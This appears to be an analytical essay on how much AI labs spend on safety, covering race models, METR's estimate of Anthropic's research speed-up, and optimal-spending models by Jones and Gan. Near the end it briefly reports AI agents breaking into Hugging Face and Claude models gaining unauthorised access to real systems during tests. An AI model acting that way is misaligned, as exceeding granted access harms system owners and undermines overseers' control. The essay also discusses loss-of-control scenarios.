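*S* is safety spending, *K* is capability spending, and *b* is how fast the required safety effort grows as capability spending rises. If *b* is 0, risk depends only on the absolute amount spent on safety. If *b* is 1, it depends on the ratio of safety spending to capability spending. A lab that quadruples its capability spending has to double its safety spending to keep risk from rising if *b* is 0.5, and multiply it by eight if *b* is 1.5.

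Suppose a lab's budget grows from $2 billion to $10 billion while safety's share falls from 10% to 5%. Its safety spending rises from $0.2 billion to $0.5 billion, and its capability spending rises from $1.8 billion to $9.5 billion. The table shows how much the lab would have to spend on safety, at its new level of capability spending, for its safety spending to be as adequate as before.

| *b* | Safety spending needed | Safety spending in fact | New adequacy (old = 1) |
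|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.20 billion | $0.50 billion | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | $0.46 billion | $0.50 billion | 1.09 |
| 0.55 | $0.50 billion | $0.50 billion | 1.0 |
| 1 | $1.06 billion | $0.50 billion | 0.47 |
| 1.5 | $2.43 billion | $0.50 billion | 0.21 |

Adequacy improves if *b* is below about 0.55 and worsens above that. If a lab in this position defended its falling share by pointing to its rising safety budget, it would be assuming that four times as much capability spending requires only about twice as much safety work. That assumption might be true, but the lab should have to justify it.

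The numbers are an illustration, and nobody has measured *b*. Measuring it would require knowing how much safety work was enough to hold risk constant at several levels of capability, but labs' records show only how much work they did. The value of *b* could also change, perhaps staying low for years while old methods keep working, then jumping when models become capable enough to defeat them.

The formula also measures changes in adequacy, not its level, so a lab could double its adequacy and still fall far short of what its models require. And if labs can copy each other's discoveries, a lab's *S* should include what other labs spend on methods it can use, as well as its own spending. For example, if a lab spends $0.5 billion and other labs spend $2 billion, half of it on methods the lab can use, the *S* that affects its risk is $1.5 billion, three times its own spending.

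If a lab keeps safety's share constant while its budget grows, *S* and *K* grow at the same rate. Adequacy then improves if *b* is below 1 and gets worse if *b* is above 1. So a constant share is a safe rule only for someone who is confident that required safety effort doesn't grow faster than capability spending.

### Why cheaper compute can make AI less safe

The same threshold appears in a model that Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) used in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* to study how the price of compute affects what AI developers spend on safety. In the model, several developers race to build a powerful AI system. They all decide at the same time how much compute to buy and how to divide it between safety and performance.

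A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, so if one developer has a performance of 6 and its only rival has 4, the first wins 60% of the time. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer suffers a loss. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause the disaster, and in another version only the winner can.

More safety compute improves a developer's odds of avoiding disaster, while better performance worsens them. Writing *S* for safety compute and *K* for performance compute, the relationship is:

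odds of avoiding disaster = constant × *S*ᵅ / *K*ᶿᵝ

Here α measures how strongly safety responds to safety compute, β measures how strongly performance responds to performance compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. The right-hand side equals a constant times (*S* / *K*ᵇ)ᵅ, where *b* = θβ/α. Safety in this model therefore rises and falls with adequacy as defined above.

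Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that *b* equals θ, and a fall in the price of compute leads every developer to buy four times as much for both safety and performance. The extra safety compute doubles a developer's odds of avoiding disaster, and the extra performance compute doubles its performance. If θ is 1.5, doubling performance divides the odds by about 2.8, so a developer that had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster would now have about 86%. If θ is 0.5, its chance would rise to about 93%. Its safety share stays the same in both cases.

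A developer could protect itself by moving some of the extra compute from performance to safety, but it would then be less likely to win. Jensen and colleagues looked for the point at which no developer could do better by changing its own choice, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. For identical developers, they found that cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β, which is the same as *b* being greater than 1. (Their introduction words this condition differently, but their derivation and plotted results support this version.)

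This result is weaker than a proof because the model is too complicated to solve with algebra. The paper instead solves it by computer for a finite set of values and checks that the pattern holds. It also assumes that safety responds to compute in the same regular way as performance does, though it acknowledges that there is much less research on how safety scales. In the model, only a developer's own safety compute reduces the risk that developer creates, which leaves out the published discoveries that make absolute spending important.

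They also allow θ to be negative, which would make *b* negative too. This might happen where only safe products perform well in the market. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they drove well but crashed often.

They also find that one lab's figures can be misleading without those of its rivals. If a government gives one developer cheap enough compute, the risk of disaster falls close to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. But a smaller subsidy can increase the risk. Even helping a developer that is somewhat more cautious than its rivals often increases the risk, since the rivals may take less care over safety to keep up. The favoured lab could therefore spend more on safety, both in total and as a share of its resources, while the overall risk rose.

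### An earlier model of the race

Jensen and colleagues built on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team in this earlier model has some level of skill but no budget, and chooses a level of precautions from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's level of precautions is also the probability that its AI is safe. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

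Two other numbers affect how many precautions teams take. The first, μ, is the highest level of skill a team can have. When it is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners. The second, *e*, is the enmity between teams. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If *n* teams compete and none of them knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, the probability of disaster is:

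1 − μ / (*e* × *n*)

The probability of disaster is zero once μ is at least *e* × *n*, where *e* is the teams' enmity and *n* is the number of teams. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams face a 50% chance of disaster and five teams face an 80% chance. If the two teams halve their enmity, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. At the original enmity, their risk rises from 50% to 67% if they learn how skilled they are.

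In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams become more reckless when more rivals enter, even though their skills and values haven't changed. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome, so a large total of safety work across the industry does not protect anyone if the winner does very little. But Armstrong and colleagues treat safety only as something that slows a team down. They leave out the main reason to care about absolute spending, which is that a published discovery could let every team be safer at the same speed.

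More recent models mostly support the concern about competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing the industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. If they are right, the industry's safety share can fall without any change in its total budget. The paper also describes work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms deciding how fast to advance, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. This is in tension with the earlier finding that knowledge increases danger. A likely reason is that firms that have agreed to slow down need a way to check whether their rivals have done so.

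Competition among a developer's customers can also encourage safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a developer that sells access to its model to businesses, which bear some of the costs when the model is unsafe. These businesses will pay more for a safer model, and competition among them generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. This is compatible with the race models, which concern competition between developers. The result is more relevant to everyday failures that customers pay for than to a catastrophe whose costs fall on everyone.

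### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

So far *K* has stood for capability spending, assuming that spending is a reasonable guide to how fast models improve. That assumption looks weaker since METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied Anthropic's development from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

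*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study by METR's researchers, who examined test scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

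METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR does not accept payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

The figure of two is a best guess, and METR would not be surprised if the true number were 1.3 or 3. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR could also have underestimated the acceleration, for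 example if further automation of research is about to increase it.

Staff estimates were much higher. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees in informal polls said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but that METR considered this very weak evidence. Employees answered with little effort, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

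Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, said that publishing it could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable in a race, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement as a result. The evidence that Anthropic has sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular figure.

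Faster progress is also different from immediate danger. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

### What a faster pace means for a constant share

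McCandlish wrote that the pace of progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". If so, a lab could fall behind even if its budget and safety share stay the same. Suppose AI assistance has the same effect as doubling the lab's capability spending but does nothing for its safety research. If *b* is 1, the lab would have to double its safety spending relative to its capability spending to keep up, which would mean raising a safety share of 6% to about 11%. If *b* is 0.5, about 8% would be enough.

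But AI probably speeds up safety research too. Safety's share of compute at Anthropic was higher in AI-led research than in research as a whole, so its safety researchers seem to use AI at least as heavily as their colleagues. If their work has also become twice as productive, a constant share could still be enough when *b* is 1. METR's estimate is about capabilities, so it doesn't show whether safety research has sped up as much.

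A growing budget helps too. Gan notes that Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, so a constant share would have given safety work about four times as much money by the end of that period. Suppose a lab used to take 12 months to reach the next level of capability and spent 1 unit a month on safety. It now takes 6 months and spends 4 units a month. Its safety spending per level has doubled from 12 units to 24, even though each level takes half as long.

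More money may not make up for lost time, however. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that when development goes twice as fast, researchers can use the AI systems at each level of capability for only half as long before stronger ones replace them. That leaves less time to study how those systems fail and to use them for safety research.

Gan's model gives a sense of how much this could matter. In the model, a lab that devotes a constant share of its resources to safety builds up safety knowledge month by month. In his main scenario, 18 months of safety research reduces later danger to about 21% of what it would otherwise be. If the lab made the same progress in capabilities in 9 months and learned about safety no faster, the figure would be about 46%. The risk of training each stronger model would therefore more than double by the end of the period. The risk from running models of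 a given capability would barely change, because the lab would have less protection but spend half as long at that level.

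## How much safety spending is enough, and when do returns diminish?

A lab can increase its safety spending in step with its own progress for years and still spend far too little, if it started too low. Economists would find the right amount by looking at the margin, meaning the effect of the next dollar. A lab should increase its safety spending as long as another dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, and stop where the two are equal. Expected harm is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of a disaster that costs $1,000 billion is an expected harm of $100 billion.

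Applying the rule requires an estimate of the marginal return, which is the extra safety that one more unit of spending buys. Marginal returns usually diminish, because a sensible lab funds its most useful projects first. A simple way to represent this is to suppose that every extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. The lab should then minimise the sum of its safety spending and the expected harm that remains:

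*S* + *L* × *h* × e⁻ᵏˢ

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss *L* of $1,000 billion, and its probability *h* is 0.1 with no safety spending. Suppose also that safety spending *S* reduces that probability exponentially, at a rate *k* of 1 per billion dollars. The first billion dollars of spending cuts expected harm from $100 billion to about $37 billion. The third cuts it from $13.5 billion to $5 billion, and the fifth from $1.8 billion to $0.7 billion. The sum of safety spending and expected harm is smallest when *S* equals ln(*kLh*)/*k*, which here is ln(100), or about $4.6 billion. The probability of disaster is then 0.1%, and reducing it further would cost more than it saved.

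### Why a lab stops too early

The $4.6 billion is based on harm to everyone. A company that cares only about profit would count only its own losses, and its owners can lose no more than the company is worth. If a lab worth $100 billion causes a disaster that costs $1,000 billion, the owners bear at most a tenth of the loss. The table shows how much a lab would spend on safety if it applied the marginal rule to its own losses.

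| Share of the harm the lab bears | Safety spending it chooses | Expected harm remaining | Spending plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4.6 billion | $1 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 50% | $3.9 billion | $2 billion | $5.9 billion |
| 10% | $2.3 billion | $10 billion | $12.3 billion |
| 1% | $0 | $100 billion | $100 billion |

A lab that bears 10% of the harm saves $2.3 billion by stopping its safety spending early, but this raises total expected harm by $9 billion. Its managers could understand the risk perfectly and still make this choice, so better information alone would not fix the problem.

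Several models of competition between developers leave out harm to the public. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on the race to build AGI, compares two competing developers with a planner who wants the best total outcome for both. The planner counts the loss from a catastrophe twice, because both developers suffer it, and so requires a bigger prize than either developer would before deploying a risky system. But the planner still counts only the developers' losses, not the public's.

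Self-interest can still produce some caution. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a disaster would permanently end the profits of both competing firms, which gives them a reason to slow down together. They could keep to a slower pace more easily if they also counted some of society's losses.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes doom less likely. They find that once the market passes a critical size, competition makes firms race even though the expected value to them of achieving AGI is negative. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in the model, but it can make doom more or less likely, depending on whether the market is above or below that size. A bigger budget for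 every lab therefore does not reliably improve safety, even if some of the extra money goes to safety work.

A government could close the gap by making labs pay for more of the harm they cause, requiring a minimum of safety work, or funding the work itself. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to monitoring and independent audits. But as Gan points out, it does not set an amount of compute for safety research.

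### When a fixed share is right

The $4.6 billion is 23% of a $20 billion budget but 4.6% of a $100 billion one. If the danger is the same at both labs, the larger lab should spend a smaller share of its budget on safety. Requiring both to spend 23% would then make the larger lab spend $23 billion, which is $18.4 billion more than the marginal rule justifies.

A fixed share can also be exactly right. Suppose the value of a lab's work depends on its capability work and its safety work multiplied together, so that neither is worth much without the other:

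value = (1 − *s*)ᵃ × *s*ᶜ

The best share of the budget for safety is *c*/(*a* + *c*), where *a* measures how strongly value responds to capability work and *c* measures how strongly it responds to safety work. A bigger budget multiplies the value of every possible split by the same factor, so it doesn't change which split is best.

This formula shows what someone has to believe to recommend a particular share. The one-third that Bengio and colleagues asked for is right if *a* is twice *c*, meaning that 1% more capability work adds about twice as much value as 1% more safety work. A 6% share is right only if *a* is almost 16 times *c*.

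The two examples differ because in one a given sum always buys the same reduction in risk, while in the other only proportions matter. But the exponential example can also produce a fixed share if the danger changes as the budget grows. The table shows the best amount to spend on safety for a lab whose budget has grown from $20 billion to $100 billion.

| What else has changed | Best safety spending | Share of the budget |
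|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4.6 billion | 4.6% |
| The possible loss is five times as large | $6.2 billion | 6.2% |
| Halving the risk costs five times as much | $15 billion | 15% |
| Both | $23 billion | 23% |

Higher stakes alone make little difference in this example, because another $1.6 billion of safety spending would offset a fivefold increase in the possible loss. The cost of halving the risk matters much more. Safety's share of the budget stays at 23% only if both the possible loss and that cost grow as fast as the budget.

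### How much society should spend

Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) applies the marginal rule to a whole economy. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per person. Jones also notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was roughly 0.3%.

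What avoiding the risk is worth is only part of the calculation, since the money might not buy much safety. Jones therefore multiplies three numbers:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Here *s* is the share of GDP that society spends on reducing AI risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. With a deliberately low effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180 years, *s* is 1.8%.

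His full model uses an exponential curve like the one above, except that part of the risk remains however much is spent. In the baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction over ten years, and spending could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year of GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only the lives of people alive today. Valuing one future generation the size of the present population raises optimal spending to 29.5% of GDP.

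These inputs are guesses, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs but zero in 33%, mainly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

In Jones's model, optimal spending is highest when safety work is moderately effective. It is 7.2% of GDP if spending a year's GDP on safety would remove 20% of the removable risk, 15.8% if it would remove 50%, and 12.5% if it would remove 80%. A small budget can therefore be right either because safety work helps too little to be worth buying much of it or because it helps so much that a small amount is enough. The size of the budget alone doesn't show which reason applies.

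In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk of AI doom, even at the low risk levels they attribute to Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic. But they compare a risky future with one that has no risk at all, so their 10% is the most that complete safety would be worth. Spending that much on work that removed only a little of the risk would be a mistake.

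They conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal", partly because so few AI publications are about safety. The conclusion may be right, but a share of publications is not directly comparable to a share of consumption.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questioned Jones's approach in his 2025 discussion of the paper. He points out that the pandemic had visible deaths and well-defined costs, whereas it is less clear what spending on AI risk would consist of. He suggests climate change as another comparison, and puts US spending on climate at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. He also asks whether the risk can be reduced without slowing AI down, since most of the measures Bengio and colleagues propose would affect development.

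Lashkari estimates that AI investment was about 1% of US GDP. Jones's average recommendation is eight times that, so labs could not meet it by reallocating their budgets. Even if a third of all AI investment went to safety, that would be about 0.3% of GDP. Much of the spending Jones has in mind would have to happen outside labs or consist of output that society gives up by slowing AI, just as most of the pandemic's cost was lost economic activity.

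Jones's estimate is therefore better evidence that society spends too little on safety than that any particular lab should spend a larger share of its resources on it. Jones says that what labs do has "huge externalities", meaning effects on people who have no say in the decision, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

### Gan's model of a lab's compute

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* is closer to the decision a lab faces. It is a preprint, and its numbers describe one 18-month scenario in which AI goes from automating a lab's coding to outperforming the best human experts. The lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. In the scenario, this allocation leads to a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI, a figure Gan takes from a worked example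 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

His 5% is a share of all compute, including compute for customers. It is about 9% of research compute alone, higher than the 6% Anthropic reported for its sample week.

Gan builds diminishing returns into the model. At the starting share of 5%, half of what the lab learns about safety comes from sources that need no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by only a fifth, and tripling it to 15% by just over a third.

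A regulator then decides how the lab divides its compute to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the 18 months, and no stage of capability may be delayed by more than 12 months.

#### Who should give up the compute

The extra compute for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. If it comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on schedule, but people get less use out of the lab's models. If it comes from capability research, progress slows, so safety researchers have more time to learn before each stronger model arrives. However, the lab then spends longer at each dangerous level of capability, and customers wait longer for better models.

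Suppose the lab has already raised its safety share to about 15% by taking compute from customers. Taking another unit from capability research would now reduce cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) by 25% more than taking it from customers. Whether that is the better choice depends on how much customers would lose, which depends on what happens to the capability researchers' chips after the 18 months. If customers can use all of those chips immediately, they lose more from a late finish than from giving up the extra safety compute now. If they can't use any of them, they lose little from a delay, and the lab should take the compute from capability research.

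The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of the lab's compute. Slowing that research then causes so little delay that it should be worthwhile no matter what customers can use later. Gan thinks Anthropic is above that threshold. The company's prospectus implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73% for everything else.

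This supports his conclusion only weakly, because "everything else" includes free users, the company's internal use and some safety work, so capability research could still be below 64%. The result also depends on how quickly the benefit to customers from each extra unit of compute declines. Gan says he chose how to model this decline rather than estimating it, and other plausible choices reverse the result.

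#### Why early spending helps

Raising safety's constant share of compute from 5% to 14.8%, with the difference taken from customers, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%. Shifting safety spending earlier lowers it to 51% with the same total loss to customers. Under this plan, the lab starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and reduces the share in steps until it reaches 5% halfway through the growth in capability. A simpler plan, with a single cut from 26% to 5%, lowers the probability to 52%.

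Early spending helps for two reasons. First, what the lab learns at the start protects it against every later danger, and very little of that benefit is left if it learns the same thing near the end. Second, customers lose less when they give up compute early, because the lab has fewer chips and less useful models then.

When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the early plan reduces it to 14%. This is a smaller drop in percentage points, but the proportional effect on danger is the same. In the model,

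probability of catastrophe = 1 − e⁻ᴴ

where *H* is the cumulative hazard. The early plan cuts *H* by almost half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 when the starting probability is 75%, and from 0.29 to 0.15 when it is 25%.

A lab that followed the early plan would report a safety share that fell from over a third to 5%. An outsider might see this as weakening commitment, even though the lab was following the model's recommended plan. But a lab could defend a falling share this way only if it had spent heavily at the start.

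The advice also relies on Gan's assumption that the speed of learning depends on safety's share and not on the number of chips. This favours giving safety its share early, while chips are few. That reason for spending early weakens if safety research benefits from the growing number of chips. The case weakens further if danger continues after the 18 months, though it doesn't disappear in Gan's main setting.

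#### What a constant share costs

A regulator might want to fix a safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan tests this approach on 13 versions of the technology. In the ten where safety work doesn't also speed up capabilities, the best fixed choice adds at most 0.28 percentage points of risk compared with the constant shares a fully informed regulator would pick.

This result compares constant shares only with each other, so it supports them less strongly than it seems to. In the main scenario, the early plan beats the best customer-funded constant share by almost 7 points. A constant share also does worse if safety work advances capabilities. If the regulator knew this in advance, it could choose a better split and reduce the risk by up to 5.9 points at the same limit on lost services.

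Gan's results also show that safety's share of compute is a poor guide to risk. In every row of the table, safety gets 14.5% of compute under the fixed rule he selects when customers can use all the freed chips. Only the productivity of safety research changes between the rows.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk with a 5% safety share | Risk with a 14.5% safety share |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the baseline | 97.9% | 96.8% |
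| Half of the baseline | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| One and a half times the baseline | 51.1% | 30.7% |

In this table, a lab with productive research and a 5% safety share is safer than a baseline lab with almost three times that share. If research is unproductive, tripling the share barely helps.

#### Which results depend on assumptions

All of these probabilities depend on assumed parameters. Gan assumes the 50/5/45 split, the square-root returns and the tenfold rise in research speed over the period. He sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, a figure that also comes from a judgement by the AI Futures Project. The baseline therefore assumes that safety research is fairly productive. If the same pause reduced the risk only to 50%, the early plan would leave the risk at 58%,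 not 51%.

The comparisons between spending schedules are more reliable than the probabilities. Early spending beat a constant share in every alternative version of the hazard Gan tried, although the advantage ranged from half a point to 8.5 points. His checks show that he solved the model accurately, but not that real safety research behaves like the model.

### What safety testing costs

The marginal rule is easier to apply to a specific measure, because it doesn't require knowing the whole curve. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post written before GPT-6 came out, estimates the cost of testing whether a model could help cause mass casualties. The author guesses that the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research have annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million, and that OpenAI might need $25 million to do similar work. He estimates that training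 GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most about a thousandth to that cost.

One writer reports that people at AI labs told him staff, complexity and delay would raise the cost of testing to about 1% of the cost of training. He guesses that outside audits and devices to verify the location of chips might add another 1%. These numbers are rough and the lab employees are unnamed, but the estimates would have to be too low by a large factor for testing to be expensive relative to training.

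Testing a model that costs $25 billion to train would cost $250 million at 1% of the training cost. Those tests are worth paying for if they reduce the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by more than 0.025 percentage points, or 1 in 4,000. They should easily do that if the danger is at all serious and the lab acts on the results.

The 1% covers only finding out whether a model is dangerous, so it isn't an estimate of adequate safety spending. It leaves out the research needed to make the model safe and the cost of protecting it in use, such as OpenAI's monitoring of its agents.

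### Have labs already reached diminishing returns?

A lab can't justify a small safety budget just by showing that its returns are diminishing. In the exponential example, returns diminish from the first dollar, yet the third billion dollars still prevents about $8.5 billion of expected harm. To justify spending no more, the lab would have to show that another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm, including harm to people outside the company.

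A lab could get some evidence by doubling the compute for a random half of its safety projects for six months. It could then test whether those projects found more of the dangerous behaviours that another team had deliberately trained into a set of models. If the projects with extra compute found 81% and the others 80%, more compute for the same work would probably be a poor investment. If they found 95% and the others still found 80%, the lab would have a strong reason to expand the work. It would still need to estimate how much harm the extra discoveries prevented.

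Records of rejected proposals would also help show whether a lab spends enough on safety. If the lab ranked its unfunded safety projects by expected benefit, outside reviewers could judge whether the best one was worth its cost. If safety teams left compute unused, that would be evidence that they had enough chips, though perhaps only because they had too few researchers to use them.

Neither Jones nor Gan provides this kind of evidence, because both assume how risk responds to spending, as Jensen and colleagues did. Gan says testing his predictions would require measuring how quickly particular kinds of safety work reduce the estimated danger. Counting publications or completed tests would not be enough, because a lab could produce more of both without making its models safer.

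Labs' behavior is some evidence against the claim that extra safety effort is nearly useless. OpenAI's Superalignment team kept asking for more compute in 2023 and 2024, so the people closest to the work thought they could use it. However, researchers often overrate their own projects, and managers may have refused because they judged the returns to be low. OpenAI also expanded its safety research during 2026, which would be odd if it thought the extra effort would achieve almost nothing. But it may have done so only because new models created new problems, and the decision is little evidence of the value of expanding further.

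The monitoring that OpenAI added after its agents broke into Hugging Face is stronger evidence. The company accepted a large extra cost soon after the accident, which suggests that it had not been making full use of a worthwhile safeguard that was already available. Other labs may not have had the same gap, and OpenAI may have closed it since.

Extra safety spending can produce poor results even when a lab still has useful things to fund. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a safety budget as how much usefulness a developer will sacrifice for safety. A larger budget reliably produces more safety if the developer chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness given up. It does so less reliably when the developer is mainly trying to satisfy regulators, staff or the public, who may want other measures. Such a lab could double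 its safety budget and gain little safety while better projects went unfunded.

Better methods can also make a smaller budget sufficient. If each dollar became ten times as effective in the exponential example, the best safety spending would fall from $4.6 billion to $0.7 billion, and the remaining risk would be a tenth as large. A lab that made such an improvement could cut its safety share and still be safer than before. But outsiders would need evidence of the improvement to tell it apart from a lab that had only cut its budget.

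## Is safety research limited by money, or by people, ideas and time?

The marginal rule assumes that a lab can turn another dollar into more safety. That may not be possible if too few people can do the research, if nobody knows which ideas will work, or if each experiment has to wait for the result of the last. A low safety share could then reflect a shortage of people, ideas or time, and raising the share would achieve little until that shortage eased.

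### Too few researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues on research at Anthropic, says that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment, because there are far more promising directions than people to work on them. Working on well-defined problems leaves researchers less time for vaguer and riskier projects, which need human judgement the most.

A shortage of people also limits what a lab can do with its chips. Suppose 50 safety researchers can each keep 100 chips busy with useful experiments. If they have 2,500 chips, doubling the allocation could double the number of experiments. If they already have 5,000, the extra chips would sit idle, even though safety's share of compute would double.

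A lab could offer higher salaries, but in the short run this may only move researchers from one lab to another. Suppose five labs employ 500 safety researchers between them, and nobody else has the skills. If all five labs double the researchers' pay, safety's share of spending rises at every lab, but the same 500 people do the same amount of research.

### Unproven ideas

After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment of this severity, and called the subject "unsettled science". If a lab can't reliably detect misalignment, it will struggle to tell which of its projects are helping to solve it.

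In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz describes Amodei as committed to the view that very competent work and moderate caution can make the risks of AI acceptable. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he finds no explanation of why Amodei expects this to continue. If making much stronger systems safe requires an idea that nobody has had yet, hiring more people to apply today's methods won't be enough.

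Uncertainty about which ideas will work isn't a good reason for a small budget, though, as long as researchers have several to try. If each of 20 approaches has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 40% if ten are funded and about 64% if all 20 are. The benefit is smaller if the approaches share an assumption that could be wrong, because they could then all fail.

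Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that AI research rarely depends on sudden insights. Ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. How fast they can do that depends largely on their tools and resources, which money can buy. The argument is plausible for capability work, where researchers can see at once that a model has failed a maths test, but less convincing for the parts of safety research where they can't easily see what has broken.

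### Experiments that have to wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues for pacing on the grounds that risk prevention needs time as well as investment. Money can't always replace time, partly because experiments often depend on the results of earlier ones. A project that needs five three-week experiments in sequence takes 15 weeks, even at a lab with ten times as many chips.

A rich lab can sometimes avoid the wait by running follow-up experiments before it knows which ones it needs. Suppose a project takes five experiments in sequence, and each has two possible results that call for different follow-ups. The lab could run all 31 possible experiments at once and finish in three weeks, for about six times the cost of running only the five it needs. For a project with ten steps, running every possible experiment would cost about 100 times as much as running only the ten needed.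 Researchers would also have to know every follow-up in advance, which they often can't when the results surprise them.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, expect slow experiments to become a bigger problem. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. They warn that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

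Speeding up one part of a project also has a limited effect, because the other parts still take as long as before. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic can't review code as fast as Claude now produces it. For example, a ten-week safety project might involve four weeks of programming, four of experiments and two of checking. If AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the project still takes 6.4 weeks.

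### When money is the limit

Critics of a low safety share can reply that money buys most of what is missing, if the lab starts early enough. It pays for chips, for salaries that attract researchers from other fields, and for training new researchers. Anthropic's fellowship programme for safety research, for example, partly produced both of the company's studies of automated alignment research. A lab that has underfunded training for years has helped cause its own shortage of researchers.

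A lab's reputation may also help it recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice of the company's. Mowshowitz points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to say this. But if Amodei is even partly right, a lab that neglects safety will find safety researchers harder to hire, so a lab's trouble hiring them is weak evidence that it lacks commitment.

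Chips can also be the limit, as they seem to have been for OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose requests for more compute managers refused.

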